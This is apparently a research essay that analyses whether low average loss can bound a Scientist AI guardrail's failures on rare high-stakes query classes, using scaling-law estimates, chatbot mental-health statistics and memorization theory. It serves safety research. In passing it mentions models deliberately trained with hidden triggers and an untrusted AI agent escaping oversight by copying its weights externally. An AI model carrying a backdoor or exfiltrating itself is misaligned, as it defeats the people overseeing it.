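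Regret is the extra loss from a wrong decision, compared with the decision the target would have led to. If an unnecessary block counts as a loss of 1, wrongly releasing an output with risk P has an expected regret of (P − θ)/θ, where θ is the risk threshold for blocking. With a threshold of 1 per cent, releasing an output with a 10 per cent risk has an expected regret of 9.

An answer leads to the wrong decision at every threshold between it and the target. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) shows that log loss adds up the regret over all possible thresholds, weighting each threshold t by 1/[t(1 − t)], while the Brier score weights them all equally. Both weightings assume that the penalties for a false alarm and a miss add up to 1 at every threshold. Log loss therefore puts more emphasis on decisions where one kind of mistake is much worse than the other,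 which the paper suggests may be desirable. But a guardrail has only one threshold, so most of the loss may come from thresholds that nobody uses.

For a guardrail, a developer could choose the value of a by deciding on the lowest risk, r, that must never get through. Among errors that release such an output, the loss is smallest when the target is r and the answer is just below θ, so a should be D(r, θ). The table shows this calculation for two thresholds, again with ε = 0.001.

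| Lowest risk that must not get through | Regret per release | a and critical mass at θ = 1% | a and critical mass at θ = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the threshold | 1 | 0.0039 nats, 26% | 0.000039 nats, 100% |
| 10 times the threshold | 9 | 0.144 nats, 0.69% | 0.0014 nats, 71% |
| 50 times the threshold | 49 | 1.61 nats, 0.062% | 0.015 nats, 6.8% |

The regret is the same in both columns, but the second error adds only about a hundredth as much log loss. When a harm is more severe, the guardrail must act on lower probabilities of it, and the predictor's average loss gives less protection against a mistake with the same regret.

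If r equals θ, then a is 0 and the bound excludes nothing. With a threshold of 1 per cent, a predictor that reports 0.9 per cent for a risk of 1.1 per cent lets the output through. This error adds only 0.0002 nats to the expected loss, so the average could stay small even if it happened on every query. This matters little if the threshold reflects the actual harm from each kind of mistake, because the regret is only a tenth of that from an unnecessary block. It matters more if the threshold is a hard limit that the developer has promised to respect.

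The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose measures how much releasing an output would raise the risk, compared with withholding it, in log-odds (ln[p/(1 − p)] for a probability p). Suppose that release would raise the risk from 0.01 per cent to 1 per cent, an increase of about 4.6 in log-odds. If the predictor gives 0.01 per cent in both cases, the predicted increase is zero, and any threshold above zero lets the output through. This error adds 0.036 nats to the expected log loss on the query about releasing the output and nothing on the query about withholding it. If the risk instead rises from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, the increase in log-odds is almost the same, but missing it adds only 0.00036 nats. For small risks, the guardrail depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, while the log loss from getting that ratio wrong is proportional to the risk itself. Bengio and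 colleagues recommend a conservative threshold to allow for estimation error, but a lower threshold doesn't help when the predictor misses the whole increase.

A large excess loss can also be harmless. Reporting 2 per cent for a 50 per cent risk gives an excess loss of 1.27 nats, but a guardrail with a threshold of 1 per cent still blocks the output. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) describes a similar effect when it compares formulas for combining two probability estimates. Given estimates of 0.3 and 0.8, the formulas return values from 0.55 to 0.86, yet four of them lead to the same decision at a threshold of 0.5.

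One response is to score the predictor with a loss that gives most weight to the thresholds people use. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) does this for medical risk models. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes that a score with all its weight on one threshold is still proper, but cannot distinguish between two forecasts on the same side of that threshold. Such a score would be acceptable for checking a guardrail, but not for training a predictor that has to answer many kinds of question.

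However, regret is never negative, so Markov's inequality applies to it too. Even if a developer could show that the guardrail's average regret was 0.0001 unnecessary blocks per query, errors with a regret of 9 could still make up as many as 1 query in 90,000, enough to include all the household-product questions.

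## Excess loss and high-stakes queries in deployed language models

The examples so far used an invented ε of 0.001 nats and an invented class that makes up 1 in 100,000 queries. Published measurements give a rough idea of both numbers for real language models. They suggest that ε is often tens or hundreds of times larger. The high-stakes classes that a developer has measured are more common than the household-product questions but still seem far below the critical mass.

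### Excess loss from scaling laws

Nobody knows the true entropy of text, but researchers can use scaling laws to estimate it, and therefore to estimate a language model's ε. They train models of different sizes on different amounts of text, fit a curve to the losses, and work out where it would level off for an infinitely large model with unlimited data.

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used the formula

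L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the irreducible loss, or the entropy of text. The second term is the extra loss because a network of limited size can't represent the best predictor, and the third is the extra loss from limited data and training. Together, these two terms are ε, with the true distribution of text as the target.

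Their published coefficients are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. They also trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size, the formula gives an ε of

406.4/(7 × 10^10)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 = 0.083 + 0.163, or about 0.25 nats per token.

Making both terms ten times smaller would require 10^(1/0.34), or about 870, times as many parameters and 10^(1/0.28), or about 3,700, times as many tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so it would rise by a factor of about 3.3 million. The resulting model would have 61 trillion parameters and need about 5,200 trillion tokens of text.

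Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to replicate the fit. They recovered 245 of the training runs from a published chart, reading each run's loss from the colour of its dot, and left out five outliers. They estimated a higher E, 1.82, which lowers the estimate of Chinchilla's ε to 0.16. They traced the discrepancy to the original fitting program, which had stopped too early, and to the original paper's rounding of β from 0.2849 to 0.28. The rounding alone raises the data term by about 15 per cent at Chinchilla's scale.

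The table compares these fits with one from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), which uses 54 data points from C4, a collection of cleaned web text. The last two columns follow from each fit's coefficients.

| Fit | Irreducible loss (nats per token) | ε for 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens | Increase in compute for a tenfold cut in ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, rounded | 1.69 | 0.25 | 3.3 million times |
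| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.69 | 0.23 | 2.9 million times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.16 | 410,000 times |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 1.87 | 0.16 | 470,000 times |

The rounded original fit and the re-estimated fit predict almost the same total loss for Chinchilla, 1.94 and 1.97 nats. But the re-estimated ε is more than a third smaller, because ε is the small part of the loss left after subtracting E, so a modest change in E changes ε a lot. With the re-estimated coefficients, reaching the running example's ε of 0.001 would take about 2 trillion times Chinchilla's training compute.

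### Uncertainty in the irreducible loss

Besiroglu and colleagues give their E a standard error of 0.03. If the predicted total loss stays at 1.97, varying E by up to two standard errors in either direction gives Chinchilla an ε between 0.10 and 0.22.

The compute figures are much less certain. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, applied the standard fitting procedure to four sets of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data, then searched for other coefficients that fitted the same runs at least as well. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data, the estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. Part of this difference arose because the standard procedure had not found the best possible fit. But on synthetic data, the estimates from two fits within 1 per cent of the best possible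 still differed by a factor of 75. A tenfold cut in ε requires extrapolating much further than 300 times, so the figures in the last column could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that subtracting E from the measured losses and fitting a straight line to the remainder on a logarithmic scale requires an extremely accurate E, especially for the best models, whose losses are closest to it. For six models in the Pythia series, leaving E out changed the fitted exponent by nearly a factor of two. An error of that size matters here because halving both exponents would square the factor by which compute must increase for a tenfold cut.

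Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) give a more recent estimate of the irreducible loss in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. They measured losses on web pages from an August 2026 crawl, because models were less likely to have seen recent text in training. They measured loss per byte, which is roughly one character of English, because different models divide text into different tokens. Their best estimate is 0.317 nats per byte, with a range of 0.260 to 0.334. The top of the range is the lowest loss any model had achieved on the text, since the irreducible loss can't be higher than that.

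For that best model, ε is therefore about 0.016 nats per byte, but could be anywhere from 0 to 0.074. At 4.7 bytes per token, the average for the Pythia models on this text, the estimate is 0.08 nats per token and the range is 0 to 0.35. The range covers only uncertainty about the floor, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call this the most important limitation of their results. As models improve, ε gets smaller but the uncertainty in E does not, so ε is hardest to estimate for the best models.

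Their data also gives a lower bound on ε that doesn't depend on E. Three models from the Delphi family, each with 9.7 billion parameters and differing only in the random seed used in training, had an average loss of 0.446 nats per byte. Averaging their log probabilities and rescaling the resulting probabilities to sum to 1 gave a combined predictor with a loss of 0.435. The combined predictor can't do better than the true distribution of text, so the average ε of the three models must be at least the difference, 0.011 nats per byte, or about 0.05 nats per token.

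The true figure is probably much higher, because combining models doesn't remove the errors they share. If the irreducible loss is 0.317, the combined predictor still has an ε of 0.118 nats per byte, about 11 times the improvement from combining. Disagreement between the models would therefore reveal only a small part of their excess loss.

### Why text is only an illustration

The ε in the Markov bound is an average over queries, but these figures are averages over tokens, so they don't give ε for a deployed system. The excess losses on successive tokens add up, so at 0.16 nats per token, a 200-token passage has an expected excess of about 32 nats, far above any error threshold in the earlier examples. But a model could reach this total just by misjudging how often writers choose one harmless phrase over another. An answer about household products, however, might depend on a single token,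 such as "safe" or "toxic", and the average is a very poor guide to the loss on that token.

Training on text also has a different target from training towards a Bayesian posterior. A model with no excess loss on text would give every continuation the probability with which it occurs. If 30 per cent of the web pages that discuss a certain mixture call it harmless, the model would give "harmless" a probability of 30 per cent in that context, even if the evidence that the mixture is toxic is overwhelming. A predictor trained towards a Bayesian posterior would instead use the pages as evidence about whether the mixture is toxic. It could answer that question much better and still have a higher loss on the text.

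After chatbots have learned to predict text, developers usually train them further on human ratings and other rewards. This training deliberately changes the probabilities of their answers, so a large divergence from the text distribution is no longer necessarily an error.

No one has published an ε for a Scientist AI predictor that could be compared with Chinchilla's. Bengio and colleagues want to train the predictor on statements that separate what somebody claimed from what is true. A page that calls a mixture harmless would be recorded as its author's claim, with details such as the source and date. The predictor would have to estimate the probability of a separate statement that the mixture is harmless. But they give only requirements for converting raw text into such statements, not a completed algorithm. Even with a trained predictor, measuring ε would require the intractable posterior.

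### How common high-stakes conversations are

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often ChatGPT's users have three kinds of high-stakes conversation: those showing possible signs of suicidal thoughts, of psychosis or mania, or of unusually strong emotional attachment to the chatbot. OpenAI describes the results as an initial analysis and gives no sample size. It says that its detection system has to accept some false positives to find enough of the real cases, and that small changes in method could change the estimates considerably.

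The table gives these estimates and the ε at which each class's mass would equal the critical mass. The calculation uses error thresholds of 0.1 nats, from the household-product example, and 2.65 nats, the loss from the dangerous answer about cleaning products.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | ε at critical mass, a = 0.1 | ε at critical mass, a = 2.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
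| Suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 0.00005 | 0.0013 |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 0.00001 | 0.00027 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 0.00003 | 0.0008 |

The share of messages is the closest match to p, because a message is roughly a query. The share of users is higher because a user counts if they show the sign at any point during the week. (For suicide, the definitions also differ. The share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages includes implicit signs.) The share of users may be more relevant to the amount of harm. If a chatbot handled every message about psychosis or mania badly, only 1 message in 10,000 would get a bad answer, but about 1 user in 1,400 would get at least one in a given week.

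At a billion messages a day, the psychosis and mania class would contain 100,000 messages and the suicide class 500,000, making them 10 to 50 times as common as the household-product questions. Even so, an ε of 0.16, the re-estimated figure for Chinchilla, is 120 to 590 times too high for the bound to exclude anything about these three classes at a threshold of 2.65 nats, and 3,100 to 16,000 times too high at 0.1 nats. The exact ratios mean little because the comparison mixes tokens of web text with messages to a chatbot, but a modest correction to either number wouldn't close such a large gap.

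The lower limit for the Delphi models doesn't depend on the entropy of text, but at 0.05 nats per token it is still about 40 times too high for the suicide class at the higher threshold. The best model in the data of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues could have a small enough ε, since its range includes 0. But nobody could show this from its loss, because the range is 0.35 nats per token wide, about 260 times the ε of 0.0013 that the bound would need. For ordinary text, then, a developer whose model was good enough couldn't prove it with an average loss.

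Limiting the failure rate to 1 per cent would require an ε a hundred times smaller than the ones in the table. In most of the messages in these classes, a single answer probably doesn't decide whether somebody comes to serious harm. Nobody has published a frequency for the messages where it does.

Rather than relying on an average, OpenAI tested models on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, chosen because they were likely to produce bad answers. An automated grader found that 27 per cent of the earlier GPT-5 model's answers complied with OpenAI's guidelines, compared with 92 per cent after an update. Failures should be less common in ordinary use. But even if these rates applied to every message showing signs of psychosis or mania, and each bad answer added 2.65 nats of loss, the update would have lowered the average loss by only 0.00017 nats, about a thousandth of Chinchilla's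 estimated ε.

### Classes with no recorded members

OpenAI could estimate these frequencies because people had already sent the messages. For some of the most dangerous classes of query, there may be no past messages to count. For example, nobody asks whether a new cleaning product reacts with bleach until the product exists, or how to respond to an outbreak of an unknown disease until it begins.

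Sometimes such a class has been too rare to appear. A class that makes up 1 in a billion queries has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing among a billion random queries. At a billion queries a day, it would come up about once a day on average, while a class that makes up 1 in a trillion would come up about once every three years. A day without a query from a class is therefore only weak evidence about which of these rates it has. The Markov bound doesn't distinguish between them either, because it is vacuous for both at any realistic ε. The difference matters a great deal if one bad answer could kill thousands of people.

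In other cases, the class is missing because the events that prompt its queries haven't happened yet. Suppose the new cleaning product goes on sale and, within a month, 1 in 100,000 queries is about mixing it with bleach. The class had a mass of 0 when the developer estimated ε, so the predictor's answers to these questions contributed nothing to the average. Even an ε of 0 on the old queries would give no guarantee about the new ones, and no amount of data from before the launch would change that.

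Developers can try to estimate the frequency indirectly. For a query that would help someone build a biological weapon, they might multiply the share of users who ask about pathogens by the share of those users who intend harm, and by the share who have the necessary skills and equipment. Each share is uncertain, and they are probably not independent. If each of the three estimates could be off by a factor of 10 in either direction, the product could be off by a factor of 1,000 in either direction. Wu and Hilton estimated very small probabilities, but for inputs from distributions they had specified themselves, and no one can specify the distribution of the public's future queries in that way.

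Guardrails raise a different difficulty, because the dangerous class depends on the correct answers as well as the questions. A guardrail might estimate, for every proposed output, the probability that releasing it would contribute to a mass-casualty attack. The developer would have billions of these queries on record, but possibly none where the correct answer was a high probability. To count the dangerous queries, the developer would have to know which outputs were dangerous, which is what the guardrail is supposed to determine. Using the guardrail's own answers to count them would miss the cases where it had underestimated the risk.

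The target posterior may also be less reliable for these classes. Evidence about a kind of event that has never happened may be sparse or indirect, and the posterior may depend heavily on the prior. Bengio and colleagues define safety relative to this posterior, so their guarantee would not cover errors in the posterior itself.

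## Whether failures concentrate on rare classes

The Markov bound allows a predictor to answer every household-product question badly, but it gives no reason to expect this. In the running example, up to 1 per cent of all answers can be bad, and household-product questions make up only 1 in 100,000 queries. If nothing makes errors more likely on those questions, the predictor should do about as well on them as on any others. The worst case might then never happen in practice.

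### If errors had nothing to do with the class

If errors are independent of the class, the failure rate within the class should be close to the overall rate, which is at most ε/a. Of the 10,000 household-product questions a day, up to about 100 would get bad answers, instead of all 10,000.

If the errors are also independent of one another, the chance that k separate queries all get bad answers is at most (ε/a)^k. With ε/a = 0.01, that bound is one in a million for three queries and 1 in 10^20 for ten. Failing on every query in a class of thousands of different queries would be practically impossible.

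The formula doesn't hold if the errors have a common cause. Suppose the predictor has a 99 per cent chance of learning the whole class correctly and a 1 per cent chance of getting all of it wrong. The expected failure rate is still 1 per cent, but the chance of failing on every query is also 1 per cent, whether the class has three queries or 10,000. Even partial dependence makes joint failures more likely. If the errors on two queries have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both answers are bad is 0.01² + 0.5 · 0.01 · 0.99, or about 0.005, which is about 50 times the chance under independence.

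Even if failures are completely independent, the risk of a death can still be high when one bad answer can kill someone. If a system gives 100 bad answers a day, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a death, the chance of at least one death is about 1 per cent a day and 97 per cent over a year.

### Why queries in a class fail together

Questions about household products share vocabulary, chemistry and often a line of reasoning. If a predictor wrongly learned that products sold for the same room are safe to mix, that one error would cause bad answers to many of these questions. Training also depends on this overlap, because practice on one question about bleach helps with the next only if the network treats the two alike.

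Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, calls the effect coupling. His model divides the data into subpopulations, such as the species in a collection of bird photographs, and assumes that a learner's predictions on members of the same subpopulation are correlated. He shows that this holds for linear classifiers when the subpopulations are different enough. It seems likely to hold for deep networks too, since they share some properties with linear classifiers and some with nearest-neighbour methods, which copy the label of the most similar training example.

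An error can also spread beyond one class. An error about ammonia, for example, could affect answers about cleaning, farming and refrigeration. The proofs in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2021) assume that subpopulations are independent, which the paper calls a significant simplification for language and images.

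But coupling can also protect a rare class. A predictor that has learned the relevant chemistry can answer questions about mixtures absent from its training data. The failure rate on a narrow class is therefore more likely to be near 0 or near 100 per cent than it would be if errors were independent, and ε doesn't determine which. Researchers have deliberately trained models that behave normally except when a rare trigger appears in the input. So a network can perform well on average and still fail completely on a rare class, though this doesn't show that ordinary training produces such networks.

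### The argument from sparsity

Bengio and colleagues give a different reason to expect that harmful errors won't coincide. Training is partly random, so the same procedure could produce many different predictors, and they argue that very few of these would be dangerous.

The designers first specify a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. A predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a chosen limit, compared with a system that never answers. The probabilities in this definition come from the posterior. The argument then has four steps:

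1. Sort all possible predictors into loss bands of equal width, according to their value on the training objective. Predictors in the same band are about equally far from the posterior overall.
2. Consider predictors with random initial weights, before any training. Some fraction of those in each band is dangerous. Call the largest such fraction R_shell.
3. Assume that training never multiplies the dangerous fraction within a band by more than a constant, C_bad, which measures enrichment.
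4. At any point in training, the dangerous fraction of each band is then at most C_bad · R_shell. Averaging over the bands gives the same limit for the probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor.

The last step, Theorem 5.26, bounds the probability of a dangerous predictor. If R_shell were one in a trillion and C_bad were 1,000, that probability would be at most one in a billion. The algebra is simple, so the argument depends on whether both quantities are small.

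For C_bad, Bengio and colleagues point out that their training method never rewards a predictor for what happens after its answers are released, so it does not directly favour dangerous predictors. It could still favour them by accident if danger happened to correlate with something that affects the optimizer, such as the size of the gradients.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate R_shell with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Suppose that severely harming 100 healthy users would take 100 wrongly approved messages per user, or 10,000 errors in all. If 1 per cent of the predictors in a loss band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all of them is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues say the 1 per cent is only illustrative and note that the theorem does not assume independence. R_shell is the actual fraction of predictors that make the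 whole pattern of errors, whatever causes it.

Without independence, that fraction could be anything up to 1 per cent. All 10,000 errors might follow from one wrong generalization, for instance that people who joke about their problems are not at risk. If the errors occurred only when five independent generalizations were all wrong, each with a 1 per cent chance, the fraction would be 10^−10, which is small but far larger than 10^−20,000.

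Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the sparsity claim has "not yet been formally established for specific scenarios", and that neither R_shell nor C_bad can be computed directly in practice. They suggest testing the claim by searching narrow loss bands for dangerous predictors. Such a search could refute the claim by finding many of them, but it could not prove the claim. Sampling from the bands that matter would also be difficult, because a network with random weights almost never has a low loss.

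### How many errors a harm needs

The theorem does not cover honest, uncoordinated mistakes, so it offers no protection on the household-product questions, where a single bad answer can kill. For harms that require between one error and 10,000, the strength of the argument depends on how many independent errors are needed.

An appendix to the paper makes this calculation possible. In its simplest case, the predictors in a band are spread evenly over a sphere around the posterior, with roughly one dimension for each possible query. Suppose a harm requires the squared errors on m particular queries to add up to c times their expected total. When m is tiny compared with the number of queries, the appendix's bound on the dangerous fraction is approximately

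exp[−(m/2) · (c ln c − c + 1)].

The table compares this with the simpler calculation from the chatbot example. It uses c = 4, so the errors have to be about twice their typical size.

| Errors needed (m) | Fraction if each error is independent and has a 1% chance | Sphere bound for c = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 28% |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 2.2% |
| 10 | 10^−20 | 3 in a million |
| 100 | 10^−200 | 10^−55 |
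| 10,000 | 10^−20,000 | 10^−5,527 |

Both calculations give very strong protection against a harm that needs 100 independent errors and very little against one that needs a single error.

The sphere also gives every query equal weight in the loss. Bengio and colleagues warn that the sparsity can collapse if the harmful errors lie in directions that the loss hardly penalizes, as errors on a rare class do. For example, if the loss is a weighted sum of squared errors and all predictors with a given loss are equally likely, the typical error on a query is inversely proportional to the square root of its weight. A query with 1/10,000 of the weight would typically have an error 100 times larger, up to the limit that probabilities allow. A harmful error might then be no larger than a typical one, in which case c is at most 1 and the bound excludes nothing. Independent errors would still all have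 to be underestimates of the risk, which would almost never happen with 10,000 errors but would happen one time in eight with three.

The number of opportunities for error also matters. Suppose a harm needs only three wrong approvals, anywhere in 1,000 safety-critical decisions. Even if each decision independently has only a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the predictor makes ten errors on average and has a 99.7 per cent chance of making at least three. The detailed version of the theorem accounts for this with a term for the number of error patterns that would cause the harm.

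Bengio and colleagues expect the harms they describe to require errors across many queries or users. This seems plausible for gradually manipulating a large group of people. It is less clear for another of their examples, in which a system escapes human oversight by copying its weights to an external server. If an untrusted AI agent proposed a single command that did this, the guardrail might have to be wrong only once to let it through.

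### Where training examples run out

Feldman's model also predicts that errors will concentrate on rare subpopulations. In many kinds of data, a few subpopulations are very common and many are rare, a pattern statisticians call a long tail. A learner may be unable to predict a subpopulation's label until it has seen an example from it. However large the dataset, it will contain only one example of some subpopulations and none of others.

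In his numerical example, the learner gets 50,000 training examples from 50,000 subpopulations. Their frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the tenth most common is a tenth as common as the first. The table gives the error rates calculated for this distribution, assuming ten equally likely labels and that the label of one subpopulation gives no information about the label of any other.

| Times seen in training | Subpopulations | Share of queries | Error rate of the best possible learner | Error rate of a learner that ignores lone examples |
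|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 37,300 | 17% | 90% | 90% |
| Once | 8,500 | 8% | 0% | 90% |
| Twice or more | 4,200 | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 50,000 | 100% | 15.3% | 22.6% |

In this model, every error falls on a rare subpopulation. The second learner's error rate is about 7 percentage points above the best possible rate, which matches Feldman's figure. The whole difference comes from subpopulations that appeared once in the training data. A class as rare as the household-product questions would have a 61 per cent chance of not appearing in the training data.

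When the training data contains only one example from a subpopulation, that example doesn't show whether the subpopulation will probably come up again or is so rare that it almost certainly won't. To do well on the more common subpopulations, a learner has to memorize lone examples of both kinds. Brown and colleagues describe tasks, including a simplified version of predicting the next word, in which any nearly optimal learner has to store almost everything about a large set of lone examples, even irrelevant details. Limiting what a network can store, for instance by compressing it or protecting the privacy of its training data, may therefore reduce its accuracy most on rare subpopulations.

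More data helps with any particular subpopulation but may not reduce the proportion of rare cases. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) notes that under Zipf's law and similar distributions, a constant fraction of entities often appears exactly once even as datasets grow. However, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of this research, says it is unclear how well the theoretical results on memorization apply to more typical datasets.

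### Accuracy by frequency

Experiments on language models mostly find the same pattern. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) studied eight versions of nanochat, a family of small language models trained on a public collection of 97 million web documents. For each test question, they retrieved up to 100 documents, kept those containing the correct answer, and used another language model to check that each one actually answered the question. They then grouped the questions by how many documents passed, from 1–5 up to 51 or more.

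For models with 1.9 billion and 2.2 billion parameters, accuracy more than doubled from the rarest group to the most frequent. Models with 561 million parameters showed no such increase and answered almost nothing correctly. On questions that people had typed into Google, one of the 1.9-billion-parameter models got 19.6 per cent right when the search had found the answer in the training documents and 0.8 per cent when it had not.

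Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight models with 172 million to 432 million parameters on about 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They estimated how often each fact appeared by counting the sentences that mentioned both of the things it connected, such as an aircraft and its manufacturer. When the models chose among several possible answers, their accuracy was 26 to 33 per cent on facts with fewer than 1,024 such sentences and 79 to 89 per cent on more frequent facts. According to the fitted curves, a fact would have to appear about 320 times as often to halve the error rate of the most efficient model, and 3,800 times as often for the least efficient.

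These models are tiny by current standards, but larger ones have a similar weakness. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) tested longer answers about entities of varying popularity. GPT-5's factuality scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.88 for popular entities and from 0.50 to 0.63 for obscure ones. The smaller Llama and Qwen models scored about twice as high on popular entities as on obscure ones.

Frequency is probably not the only cause. *LMEnt* (2025) found that it did not fully determine which facts a model learned and forgot, and suggested that when a fact first appears in training might also matter. These tests also mostly concern isolated facts, such as people's birthdays, which a model can rarely infer from other facts. The evidence is therefore weaker for queries whose answers follow from general principles, such as which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, where knowing why bleach reacts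 with ammonia helps with many products that contain either.

### Ignorance and deviation from the target

A wrong answer to a question about a rare fact need not add excess loss. If the data contain no information about somebody's birthday, the posterior gives each date a probability of 1 in 365. A predictor that does the same has an excess loss of 0, even though any date it picked would almost certainly be wrong. This is ignorance, which the posterior should represent as uncertainty. If the predictor instead gives 90 per cent to one date and divides the rest evenly, its excess loss is 2.28 nats. Only this deviation from the posterior counts towards ε under the Scientist AI target.

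The distinction changes the meaning of a well-known result. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, consider arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that follow no pattern. They prove that after a model has learned to predict text, its rate of false statements about such facts is at least roughly the share that appears exactly once in training. This share, the singleton rate, estimates how likely the next fact is to be one the model has never seen. The bound is

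error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/(smallest number of wrong answers) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples and δ measures miscalibration, which ordinary training on log loss tends to keep small. It holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent. If 20 per cent of the training examples are birthdays that appear once, N is 100 million and δ is 0, the model will be wrong at least 18 per cent of the time.

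These errors can occur without any excess loss. A language model that correctly gives every date a probability of 1 in 365 still has to pick one when it generates a sentence, and it will usually pick the wrong one. A predictor that reported the probabilities instead would not mislead anyone. The theorem is therefore strong evidence that ignorance is concentrated on rare facts, but it doesn't show that a model's probabilities are further from the correct ones on those facts.

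Most accuracy tests don't distinguish uncertainty from confident error either. Christoph and colleagues recorded only which answer each model ranked highest, so a model that slightly preferred a wrong answer got the same score as one that was confident in it. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks give no credit for answering "I don't know", which encourages developers to train models to guess.

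Some models seem to adjust their answers when they lack information. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured the share of known facts about an entity that a model could recall and the share of its statements that were correct. GPT-5.4 recalled 34 per cent of the facts about the least popular entities and 47 per cent about the most popular. But its statements about the least popular entities were correct more often, at 69 per cent compared with 62 per cent. It may have made fewer claims when it could recall less. DeepSeek V3.2 did worse on obscure entities by both measures.

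For a guardrail, uncertainty that the predictor reports accurately is usually the safer kind of error. If the evidence leaves a 30 per cent chance that a mixture is toxic and the predictor reports 30 per cent, a guardrail that blocks anything above 1 per cent will block the output. Too much uncertainty would make the guardrail block many harmless outputs, but it would not let the dangerous ones through.

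Some direct evidence suggests that deviations concentrate where a learner has little information. The small transformer that Agarwal and colleagues tested deviated from the exact posterior far more on new inputs than on repeated ones. Feldman's second learner also deviates from the best possible predictions only on subpopulations it has seen once. If it gave all ten labels equal probability on those queries, and the best learner was certain of the answer, its excess loss would be 2.3 nats on each of them and zero on the rest.

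A query can be rare in the Scientist AI predictor's training even if the dataset contains plenty of evidence about the answer. The posterior depends on the whole dataset, but training scores the predictor only on the queries the developer samples. Suppose chemistry textbooks in the dataset make it almost certain that a particular mixture is toxic, but each sampled query has only a 1 in a billion chance of being about that mixture. If the developer samples 10 million queries, there is a 99 per cent chance that none of them is about it. The predictor might still get the answer right by generalizing from other chemistry questions, but it would not have been tested on the mixture during training.

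## Training guarantees that reach a rare class

A developer who worries about toxic gas can add more questions about it to the training data. This is one of five methods that can bring the bound on the error rate for a rare class below 100 per cent. Each method needs something that a low average loss doesn't provide, such as a list of the dangerous questions or permission to leave some queries unanswered.

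### Giving the class more weight

If questions from a class make up a share w of the training queries, whatever their share in use, then w takes the place of the class's mass in the Markov bound:

class failure rate ≤ min(1, ε/(a · w)).

In the running example, where ε is 0.001 nats and a is 0.1, household-product questions are far too rare for a guarantee. Suppose the developer raises their share of the training queries to 10 per cent and still gets ε down to 0.001 on the new mixture. Then at most 10 per cent of household-product questions can get bad answers. The bound on the other queries becomes only 11 per cent weaker, because their share falls from nearly all of the training queries to 90 per cent.

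Even a developer who trained only on household-product questions could not guarantee a failure rate below ε/a, or 1 per cent, without a lower ε.

Bengio and colleagues' design for Scientist AI gives extra weight to safety-relevant queries. Under Requirement 5.17, the total weight of these queries in the training objective must be at least τ_s, a positive number that the designers choose. The queries include the guardrail's questions about harm and every query where releasing an answer could change the probability of the harmful event.

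Suppose τ_s is 0.1 and ε is 0.001. Reporting 0.01 per cent for a 1 per cent risk adds 0.0362 nats of loss, so the share of safety queries with an error this large can be as high as 0.001/(0.1 · 0.0362), or 28 per cent. The developer would need an ε of about 0.000036 to lower that limit to 1 per cent. Both figures assume that the safety queries in use resemble the ones in training.

Any subclass that makes up less than 28 per cent of the safety queries could still fail completely. If the developer divides the safety weight equally among 1,000 kinds of harm, the predictor could make this error on every query about 276 of them. Giving each kind its own weight doesn't solve the problem, because the weights can't add up to more than 1. At a threshold of 0.1 nats, a class needs a weight above 1 per cent to get any guarantee, so at most 99 separate classes can have one at the same time.

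Before any of this, the developer has to identify which queries belong to the class. A search for product names would probably find most of the household-product questions. The class in Requirement 5.17 is much harder to identify, because deciding whether an answer could contribute to a disaster is close to the task the guardrail is meant to perform.

The extra queries also need valid training signals. A chemist can say which mixtures are toxic, but nobody has a record of what would have happened if a system had released a particular laboratory protocol. Bengio and colleagues describe an objective in which one part trains the predictor to explain past data and another trains it to make predictions about the future that follow from those explanations. If an explanation were wrong, the error would carry over to the safety queries, and giving those queries more weight would only make the predictor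 reproduce the error more closely.

### Training on the worst examples

A developer who can't name the class could instead try to get every training example right, including any rare ones. *Minimizing the Maximal Loss* (Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler, 2016) compares training on the average loss with training on the largest loss of any example. With a million examples and a loss of 1 for each mistake, an average loss of 0.001 allows up to 1,000 mistakes, while a maximum loss below 1 allows none.

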